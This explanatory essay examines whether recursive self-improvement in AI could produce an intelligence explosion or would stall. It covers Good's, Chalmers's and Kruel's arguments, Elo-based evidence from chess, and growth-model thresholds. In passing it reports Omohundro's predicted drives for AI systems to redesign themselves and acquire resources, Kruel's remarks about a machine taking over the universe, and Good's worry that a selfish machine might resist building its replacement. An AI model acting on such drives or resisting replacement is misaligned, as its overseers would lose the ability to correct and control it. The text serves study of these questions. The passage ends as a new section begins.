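# Diminishing returns to intelligence, the limits of search, and whether self-improving AI is feasible

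## Self-improving AI and the argument that it would stall

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then does the same. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates and raises capability far above human level. Whether one could happen depends largely on whether each gain in intelligence is enough to produce the next. People who expect an explosion think it is, because a smarter machine is better at designing machines. Sceptics answer that the gains from more intelligence shrink soon above human level, that better designs take time, equipment and luck as well as intelligence, and that a rational machine would eventually have better uses for its resources than improving itself.

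### Good's argument

The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, follows this with a 1959 paper in which the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for such a change. Good named the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where the argument takes up one short paragraph. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the steps that Good left to the reader. The full argument is as follows.

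1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine is itself something people can design, so it could design a machine better than itself.
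5. The same reasoning applies to the better machine, and to each successor in turn.
6. If every machine does what it is able to do, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Only the first three steps follow, more or less, from the definition. Step 4 assumes that a better design exists and can be reached. Step 5 assumes that extra intelligence brings extra skill at design, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis and considered the most crucial assumption in the argument. Step 6 assumes that the machines use their abilities. Chalmers called anything that might stop them from doing so a "defeater", such as a disaster, active prevention or disinclination.

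Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Chalmers's quotation ends before this condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints the passage, includes it.

Chalmers also restated the argument as three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++, each unless a "defeater" prevents it. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. Someone who thinks that self-improvement stalls can accept human-level AI, and even AI+, but reject the step from AI+ to AI++.

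In principle, an explosion in AI speed could happen without an explosion in intelligence, or the reverse. Chalmers described a "speed explosion", in which human-level AI systems design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own working time, the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the total approaches four years. The designers think faster after each doubling but don't become more intelligent.

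Good considered several ways in which the process might fail. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and supposed that "a further small percentage increase in cost" would buy the level of a baby Newton or better. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. The supposition about cost is important because it is a guess that intelligence just above the ordinary human level would cost little more to build. Good allowed that there might be a ceiling to machine intelligence, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. He also thought that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. An editor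 of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

### Recursive self-improvement and expected utility

A system improves when it solves the same problems faster or with less memory, makes fewer errors, or solves problems that it could not solve before. Self-improvement is recursive when the system also gets better at making improvements. When engineers upgrade a program, the change is not self-improvement. A program that adjusts its own settings by a fixed procedure does improve itself, but not recursively, because the procedure is no better at making the next adjustment.

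*Levels of AI self improvement* makes the common comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction grows exponentially if each split causes more than one further split on average. Below that threshold, it dies out. Similarly, a self-improving system may use its gains to make further gains and still stall because the feedback is too weak.

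Chalmers pointed out that recursive self-improvement could begin with a system much less intelligent than a human, as long as that system and each of its successors could produce a better one. The process also does not require a machine with its own goals, since people and their tools can form a self-improving loop together. However, the sceptical argument concerns a machine that decides for itself whether to improve, so the argument must include an account of how the machine decides.

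The standard account is expected utility. Suppose that an agent's goals assign a number, its utility, to every possible outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the outcomes it might have, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an AI system runs a paperclip factory for a year and values each box of paperclips at one unit. If it simply runs the factory, it will certainly make 100 boxes. If it spends the early months redesigning itself, it has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and making 500 boxes by the end of the year, and a 70 per cent chance of failing and making only 20.

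- Run the factory: 1.0 × 100 = 100
- Redesign first: (0.3 × 500) + (0.7 × 20) = 164

The maximiser redesigns itself, although the attempt will probably fail. If the chance of success falls to 10 per cent, the redesign is worth (0.1 × 500) + (0.9 × 20) = 68 boxes, less than the 100 expected from running the factory, so the maximiser chooses the factory. The two options are worth the same when the chance of success is one in six. To the maximiser, intelligence is worth only what it adds to the expected number of boxes of paperclips.

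A well-known argument holds that self-improvement will usually be worthwhile for an AI. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that autonomous systems will ultimately want to redesign themselves completely to increase their expected utility. On this view, almost any goal gives a machine a reason to improve itself, because removing any irrationality lets it get more of what it values from the same resources. Omohundro qualified this by saying that a sufficiently powerful system should come close to the best rational behaviour "for its level of resources". Sceptics question how much those resources allow and how hard it is to get more.

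### Kruel's argument

Alexander Kruel put the sceptical case together around 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members took the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously. Kruel wrote there as XiXiDu and, between 2011 and 2013, published *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, in which various people answered questions about the dangers of AI. Kruel aimed much of the criticism at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the consequences of an intelligence explosion. The institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and depended more on new insight than on faster hardware, and Kruel asked where that insight would come from.

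The fullest statement is Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011). Reduced to its premises, the argument is this:

1. **Returns.** Returns to intelligence diminish soon above human level.
2. **Resources.** Finding the next improvement depends mostly on resources other than intelligence.
3. **Choice.** A rational agent improves itself only while doing so beats the other uses of its resources.

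Therefore, an expected-utility maximiser that improves itself to far above human level is either infeasible or possible only after a long series of earlier designs, with no large jump from one to the next.

Diminishing returns, in the first premise, means that each further unit of input yields a smaller gain than the one before, though the gains may never stop. Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight that picks out discoveries in the dark. A brighter light reaches farther, but the discoveries may also be more spread out farther away. An intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the gaps between discoveries. Kruel saw no reason to assume that it would, and suspected that each gain in intelligence also makes the next one require more computation, since a more complex mind is harder to understand and redesign. Kruel noted that many people cannot cope with the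 complexity of a worm's brain.

The premise about resources has two parts. The first is that a designer has to search the space of all candidate designs for a mind to find a better one. Kruel thought intelligence was well suited to problems that someone has already defined, but that dramatic improvements come from "unknown unknowns", things nobody yet knows to look for. In Kruel's view, both intelligence and evolution depend on luck to find these. Kruel drew on flight, altruism and the history of science for support. The second part is that a machine that needs more chips, factories or experimental results to become smarter has to obtain them with the intelligence it already has.

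The premise about choice is close to a definition. An expected-utility maximiser takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, and self-improvement is one option among several. Kruel named two alternatives, pursuing the final goal directly with existing abilities and investing in some other aid, such as better sensors. The premise gets its force from the argument's other two premises, which give reasons to think that alternatives like these will become better options than self-improvement early on. Weak returns reduce what the AI gains by improving itself, and scarce resources increase what it must give up to do so.

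Kruel's own claims were weaker than those in the numbered version. He wrote that "we simply don't know" whether intelligence quickly hits diminishing returns, and he treated the usefulness of intelligence in finding new designs as an open question. He objected that believers in an intelligence explosion had assumed favourable answers. He doubted that the evidence could support a probability easily above 1 per cent, which is far from proving that one cannot happen.

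Kruel's *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011) sets out what must be shown to establish that an intelligence explosion is likely. The post quotes a draft analysis that considers an explosion fairly likely because it "can come about through many different paths", any one of which would be enough. Kruel replied that all the paths share requirements that must be met together. For example, Mary may go to the supermarket because she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine, but in every case she must have money and the shop must be open. If four independent requirements each have a probability of 70 per cent, the probability that all four are met is only 24 per cent. One commenter objected that the contrast between disjunctive and conjunctive claims is false, since either form can be logically rewritten as the other. That is correct, so the likelihood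 of an explosion depends on how probable each requirement is and how far the requirements depend on one another, whichever label is used.

Kruel added a further condition, that a machine's goal must leave room for Omohundro's drives toward self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. Kruel argued that the drives therefore depend on how precisely someone has specified the goal. A machine built to make ten paperclips gains almost nothing from greater intelligence if its utility reaches the maximum once ten exist, but it always has a use for more ability if every further paperclip counts as much as the last. An instruction to make paperclips also does not settle how soon they should exist, so the machine has no reason to hurry unless it places some value on time or waiting carries some risk. Kruel expected designers to routinely build limits of time, space and energy into any advanced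 system, and thought it far-fetched that a machine without such limits would naturally want to take over the universe as fast as possible. This condition is independent of the three premises, because a machine with a modest goal might not pursue greater intelligence even if the returns were excellent.

### Four things that "infeasible" can mean

The word "infeasible" in Kruel's conclusion covers several claims of very different strength, and they do not rest on the same premises.

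| Self-improvement far above human level is... | What would then be true | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| impossible | No system could get there, whatever anyone spent | A hard limit close to human level, which is more than premise 1 states |
| possible but not worth the cost | Better designs exist, but a maximiser does better by leaving them alone | Premise 3, together with premise 1 or premise 2 |
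| possible but slow | The rounds of improvement succeed, but they take years or decades | Premise 2, for resources that nobody can hurry, or a mild form of premise 1 |
| possible but ending at a low level | Improvement starts, works for a while and stops not far above human level | Premise 1, together with premise 3 or a hard limit |

Kruel's premises give the least support to the claim that self-improving AI is impossible. Diminishing returns can still be positive, and resources in short supply may still exist somewhere. Kruel's own comparison was about difficulty, since he chose antimatter weapons, which people could build in principle but which are far harder to make in practice.

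The claim that self-improvement would be slow is the easiest version of the argument for a sceptic to defend, because it does not require the machine to turn down any improvement. A maximiser might judge every round worthwhile and still wait years for a factory to be built or an experiment to finish. This version also best fits a long chain of designs without leaps. But a slow process can go a very long way, so showing that self-improvement would be slow does not show that it would end near human level.

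Shrinking gains alone do not imply that self-improvement would end early, because gains that shrink at every step can still add up without limit. The sceptic also needs either a ceiling on the total gain or the premise that the agent will choose to stop once the next gain is no longer worth the resources it requires.

Premise 3 is about the cost of self-improvement to the machine, judged by the machine's own goals. A company or government has different goals, and may pay for the next system even if the current one, left to itself, would go back to making paperclips.

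## What counts as an intelligence plateau

An intelligence plateau is a level above which further gains in capability are impossible, or too small to justify the resources they require. Slow progress alone is not a plateau, because a machine that improves slowly may never level off.

### Ceilings, shrinking gains and slow progress

Suppose three AI systems each start with a capability of 100 on some scale and improve themselves in rounds. Each gains 50 points in the first round, but after that their gains follow different rules.

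| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: each gain is half the one before | 100 | 150 | 175 | 187.5 | 193.8 | 196.9 | 199.9 |
| Diminishing returns without a ceiling: the gain in round n is 50/n | 100 | 150 | 175 | 191.7 | 204.2 | 214.2 | 246.4 |
| Slow progress: every gain is 50, but each round takes ten years | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 600 |

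After two rounds, nobody could tell from the systems' scores which one has a ceiling of 200 and which one, with gains that shrink as 50/n, will eventually pass every level.

A system with no ceiling can still take a very long time to reach a given level. With gains of 50/n, the system passes 300 in round 31, 400 in round 227 and 1,000 only after about 37 million rounds, which would take about 100,000 years at one round a day. If each round uses resources, the system also reaches a plateau in the sense that the next gain is no longer worth the resources it requires. Where that happens depends as much on the resources each round uses as on the size of the gains.

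The slow system reaches 1,000 in 180 years, and its gains never shrink. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) separates limits on the level of capability from limits on how fast it rises. With a cap on the points gained per year, the graph of capability approaches a straight line, and with a cap on the percentage gained per year, it approaches an exponential, so it doesn't flatten in either case. Ord thinks a limit on the rate is quite likely, because each round of improvement probably takes some minimum time.

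### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six ceilings that could stop an AI system from improving, and notes that discussions sometimes tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the highest one.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself, which no new technology can raise. An optimal reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would still fail to predict some chaotic systems. It could also lose an unbalanced game. For example, a perfect chess player that starts without its queen should lose to another perfect player that starts with one.

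A given amount of matter and energy can also support only so much intelligence, even with the best possible hardware and algorithms. The Solar System has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. If a mind that used the whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that used a single star, a mind that had reached the limit for one star could improve further only by acquiring more stars, which would take a very long time.

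The other four ceilings are less permanent. The hardware paradigm sets one of them. Even an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of the computation that physics allows, and a different kind of hardware could go further.

Another plateau belongs to the algorithmic paradigm, since even an optimal neural network may be much less intelligent than the best program that could run on the same computers. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord examined measurements of language models that OpenAI published in 2020. If accuracy is defined as the inverse of the models' prediction error, it grew roughly as the twentieth root of computing power. Doubling the accuracy therefore took 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Each year, researchers improved algorithms enough to cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Ord pointed out that this reduces the computation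 needed at every level of accuracy, but doesn't make it rise less steeply as accuracy increases. A new way of learning might do that. People are some evidence that one exists, because they acquire general intelligence without reading an entire internet of text.

Training data can also set a ceiling. Much knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, so a system trained on every book about violin-making may still lack what violin-makers learn through practice. New data would raise this ceiling, and so might a learning method that needs less data.

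Finally, self-improvement may stall even earlier because of a limitation in the system that begins it. Ord gives the example of an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own "scaffold", the software that gives an AI model its tools and organises its work. The agent may find some improvements, but Ord expects them to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Retraining the model, or starting again from a different one, would get past this limit.

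The distinction matters for Kruel's conclusion because any of the six might stop a particular machine soon above human level, but only the first two would also limit every later machine built with the same resources. Two projects could stall at different levels, and a stalled project could resume progress when somebody invents a better chip or learning method. The stalled machine might invent it, but would have to do so with the intelligence it had when it stalled.

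Nothing in Ord's list implies a ceiling near human ability, which would need separate evidence. A system could also level off before it approaches perfection. Ord suggests that its growing size or complexity could hold it back, which is close to Kruel's suspicion that a more complex mind is harder to redesign.

### Felten's argument from chess

Whether returns diminish depends on how one measures capability. Chess has had a standard measure for decades, the Elo rating, which expresses playing strength as a number of points. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used it to challenge Good's argument on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Since the 1980s, computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially, while the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line.

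Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. An exponential increase in a machine's intelligence would then produce only a linear increase in its skill as a designer. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a long time T it has grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, T log T increases 15-fold, while T itself increases 10-fold. Felten said nobody could be sure machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible and thought people who expect an explosion had to explain why machine design would be different.

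One reason for the pattern in chess is that each extra turn a player looks ahead multiplies the number of sequences to consider. If a player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 sequences, and looking six turns ahead means considering a million.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found similar relationships in five fields. Ten times as much computing power went with:

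- 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in the board game Go
- an error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller in temperature forecasts three days ahead
- 6.7 more points, out of 100, for predictions of how proteins fold
- a success rate 43 percentage points higher when the oil company BP drilled exploratory offshore wells, after allowing for the fact that the easier sites had already gone

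Computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance. The protein figure is based on only five models, so it is much less reliable than the figure for Go, which is based on 104 observations.

These results also don't cleanly separate the effect of computing power from that of better design. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, while their computing power grew by 38 per cent a year. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, computing power would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points. But that figure also includes gains from any algorithms that improved over the same period, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate implicitly includes the algorithms needed to use the extra power. They also cited a study which found that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 personal computer would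 have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Better design evidently made a large difference, and a self-improving AI would be working on design.

### One chess record on four scales

The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, A's expected score is

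E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent. If we ignore draws, the odds that A wins are

E / (1 − E) = 10^(D/400)

Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Ord observes that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more fundamental measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. When Elo rises linearly, this strength rises exponentially. A program that gains 37.6 points a year improves its odds against an opponent of fixed strength by 24 per cent a year, which doubles them about every three years.

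The same thing happens when we compare performance with computing power. The table shows a program playing against its original version, again without draws, with a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Computing power | Elo lead | Expected score | Odds of winning one game | Odds of winning two games against losing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
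| 10× | 242 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 100× | 484 | 94% | 16 to 1 | 263 to 1 |
| 1,000× | 726 | 98% | 65 to 1 | 4,266 to 1 |

Every column describes the same programs playing the same games, but the returns depend on the measure. On the Elo scale, returns diminish severely, since each equal gain requires ten times as much computing power as the last. Returns in expected score look even worse, because the score is approaching its maximum of 100 per cent. The odds of winning one game rise fourfold for each tenfold increase in computing power, so returns still diminish, but much more gently. The odds of winning two games rise 16-fold for the same increase, so returns increase.

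Felten addressed this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that anyone can turn linear growth into exponential growth by changing the scale, and that an exponential version of Elo would predict results equally well. He preferred Elo because the US Chess Federation had divided players into 200-point classes long before anyone used ratings to argue about AI. That is a good reason to think Elo suits the way people classify chess players, but only weak evidence that a point of Elo corresponds to a fixed amount of skill at designing machines, as the argument requires. One reader objected that games only put players in order, so any number attached to their skill is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that other tasks have natural measures, such as the percentage of images a system gets wrong.

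Felten also pointed out that chess has a ceiling on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes one mistake in every 100 moves and each game lasts 50 moves. The player makes no mistakes in about half of all games, and draws those even against a perfect opponent. Those draws earn at least 25 per cent of the available points, which puts the player no more than 200 Elo points below perfection. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600. The best programs were then at 3400 to 3500 and gaining about 50 points a year, so he expected progress to flatten within a few years.

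Tests by the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, don't yet show this. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 over version 18. Elo ratings are comparable only within the group of players that produced them, so adding these gains to the 2018 ratings can't show that Stockfish has passed 3600. Chess does have a ceiling, but the forecast of when programs would reach it was too early.

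### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A rating and its logarithm are similar. Switching between them can turn exponential growth into linear growth, or increasing returns into diminishing ones, and can change whether growth is faster than exponential. But it can't create or remove a ceiling, or change whether capability in a mathematical model reaches infinity by a particular date, a possibility that matters for Ord's growth equations.

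The systems at the start of this section show the difference. We can rescale their results by dividing the total gain after each round by 50 and raising e (about 2.718) to that power. For the system with gains of 50/n, the first five results are 2.7, 4.5, 6.3, 8.0 and 9.8. The steps are now almost equal, so the diminishing returns have disappeared. For the system with a ceiling, they are 2.7, 4.5, 5.8, 6.5 and 6.9. These still approach a limit, but it is now 7.4 instead of 200.

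Some facts don't depend on which scale we use, such as which of two programs usually wins, or the year a program first beat the world champion. A claim that progress is slow can therefore be definite if it includes a specific achievement and date. Kruel's premise that returns diminish soon above human level is less definite, because it could be true on one reasonable scale and false on another.

### Measures that run out

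Two measures may also be dissimilar because one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Engineers often measure the average time a system runs between failures. A system that fails on 1 per cent of its tasks completes about 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails on 0.1 per cent completes about 1,000. For a system that never fails, the average is infinite, but reliability is at its maximum of 100 per cent. Ord argues that such an infinite score is quite possible and doesn't imply infinite intelligence.

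The same caution applies to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. The benchmark that Ord discusses has no tasks longer than 16 hours. If METR could keep adding longer ones, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer work that METR tests. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation.

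Similar gaps could remain even with unlimited computing power. Much recent training has relied on tasks whose answers a program can check automatically, such as mathematics problems. Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists, even if computation is free. A system could then reach its maximum in mathematics and remain below human level at something else. A plateau or steady progress on one measure is therefore only weak evidence about whether there is a general plateau.

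A measure with a maximum can also hide gains that matter. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considered a task where each right answer has a fixed value and an AI's error rate falls exponentially. The AI adds nothing until it makes fewer errors than people, then quickly adds a lot, and then adds almost nothing more as its errors approach zero. Felten allowed that doing one task better might help with others. Even a small improvement can have a large effect when a job has many steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a 100-step job succeeds 37 per cent of the time, but at 99.9 per cent per step it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

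One possible scale is the value of the gains. Felten expected the value of computing to show sharply diminishing returns too, and gave the example of human health, which had improved only modestly with each doubling of computing power. Ord suggested in Forethought's essay that financial returns might instead grow much faster than technical scores, and perhaps faster than spending, because a system that could replace a large share of human labour would be enormously valuable.

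An expected-utility maximiser's goals determine which scale to use. In the paperclip factory, a redesign with a 10 per cent chance of success was worth an expected 68 boxes, so the AI preferred to run the factory and make 100. If it valued the square of the number of boxes instead, running the factory would be worth 10,000 and redesigning would be worth (0.1 × 500²) + (0.9 × 20²) = 25,360, so it would redesign itself. Squaring keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the AI's goal.

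## When diminishing returns stop a feedback loop

According to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, an increase in intelligence always yields at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that system can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so can every successor. By the 49th generation, the latest system would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

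Chalmers pointed out that the thesis needs to hold for just one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human level. A physical limit on intelligence therefore doesn't defeat the argument unless the series reaches that limit within the 49 generations. The argument also works for any ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, so it doesn't depend on there being a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers suggested programming as one such ability. It's a separate question whether systems that got better at programming would also get better at science.

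The thesis fails if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. After infinitely many generations, the total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point, and nearly all of the gain comes from the first four generations. If generation n instead gained 10/n per cent, intelligence would grow without limit, as it did with the earlier gains of 50/n per cent, but it would take about 620 generations to double.

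Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but still found the thesis plausible. He argued that Alan Turing was only a somewhat better designer than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Thorstad added that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so we can learn little about intelligence from the example. Both objections are sound, but they only remove Chalmers's support for the thesis and don't refute it.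 To find out when the thesis would fail, we need a model of how research leads to progress.

### The idea-production equation

The economist Charles Jones published such a model in 1995 to explain how research improves technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. The equation is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the efficiency of AI algorithms. If researchers halve the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, A doubles.
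- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A increases.
- **R** is the amount of research under way at a given time.
- **δ** is a constant for how productive research is.
- **λ** describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.7, they make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- **β** describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a constant amount of research raises A by a constant percentage each year. If β is greater than 0, the percentage falls as A rises.

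With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, percentage growth slows down for good. The outcome may be different if AI systems do all the research. Suppose they run on a fixed number of chips, C. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent, p, is therefore 1 + λ − β. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if p is greater than 1.

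We can also write the threshold condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns parameter. For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, λ times the growth rate of research must equal β times the growth rate of A, so each doubling of research goes with r doublings of efficiency. Economists can therefore estimate r from the two growth rates, without measuring λ and β separately.

The threshold is easiest to understand when λ = 1. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^β times as much research as the one before, while the number of AI researchers doubles. Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, even if ideas get harder to find at every step.

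Neither δ nor C affects r. A project with more chips or more productive researchers completes every doubling sooner, but this doesn't determine whether the doublings get shorter or longer. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements amplify one another from round to round if this number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. Higher baseline productivity speeds up progress without necessarily raising the number above 1, so fast progress alone isn't evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

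### Growth above and below the threshold

Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 7.4 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| 5th doubling | 13.8 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| 10th doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
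| 20th doubling | 26 years | 6 months | 13 days |
| Total for 20 doublings | 136 years | 10 years | 43 months |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. A thousandfold improvement takes 15 years and a millionfold improvement takes 136. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but the system eventually reaches any given level.

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The times form a geometric series, so under the formula, infinitely many doublings take 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months.

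The example with r = 1.2 simplifies by setting β = 1. This requires λ = 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, which Jones's model normally rules out. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the formula reaches infinity after 55 months instead of 46. So r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β.

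Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real system to reach infinity. A formula can describe most of a period of growth well and still fail near the end, just as exponential growth describes a population well until it runs short of food. Ord also notes that A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

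### Adding a ceiling

A ceiling requires an extra term. If K is the highest possible efficiency and k stands for δ × C^λ, one simple version is

dA/dt = k × A^p × (1 − A/K)

When A is small compared with K, the last factor is close to 1 and makes almost no difference. When A reaches half of K, the factor halves the rate of progress, and when A reaches K, progress stops.

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting efficiency. At r = 1.2, percentage growth accelerates for about 30 months, until efficiency has risen 167-fold, and then begins to slow. By month 46, when the original formula would have reached infinity, the system is within about 1 per cent of the ceiling. At r = 0.7, the system takes about 37 years to get equally close to the same ceiling.

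An r below 1 therefore slows progress without creating a limit, and any limit that already exists remains even if r is above 1. Evidence that r is below 1 would support Kruel's conclusion only by showing that each doubling takes longer than the last and so uses more of the machine's time.

### When research doesn't keep up with efficiency

The threshold r > 1 assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of useful research. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a more general condition. Acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

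- r
- the percentage by which useful research increases when AI capability rises by 1 per cent
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent

If r is 1.2 but a 1 per cent rise in capability adds only 0.8 per cent to useful research, the product is at most 0.96 unless capability rises more than proportionally with efficiency. Growth slows when the product is below 1. By one rough estimate, the feedback is currently too weak to sustain acceleration without more labour or computing power, but it is getting stronger.

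One dispute about the second number is over how much copies of an AI researcher add. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the computing power available to run them. A commenter objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, whereas each new human researcher brings different training and ideas. The co-author replied that a company able to copy an imaginary engineer called Ava would get the same talent each time, while one that kept hiring would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. Copies could also retrain and work on different problems. The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava would add roughly proportional output, but expected returns to diminish as the company filled up with them.

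The numbers can also change as a system improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of AI research than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part 1,000 times as efficient reduces the total computation to 50.05 per cent of the original, so the whole process becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the first part. Some components also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

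Even if algorithms kept improving at an accelerating rate, AI's other abilities might not. Training methods are easy to test automatically, so AI could become extremely good at improving them while its broader abilities progress slowly for lack of data. This is a concrete version of Chalmers's question about whether other abilities would improve along with programming.

The fixed-hardware model might also understate growth, because more capable AI can earn money that its owners can spend on more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. A software loop too weak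 to accelerate by itself could therefore be part of a larger loop that does accelerate.

All these results come from models that follow Jones's approach. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, this is one of the two main approaches in current growth theory, but people in the effective altruism community have used it almost exclusively when forecasting the effects of AI.

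### Generation time

The equations above treat progress as continuous, but developers have to design and train a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one complete round the "generation time" and shows that it makes infinite growth much harder to achieve.

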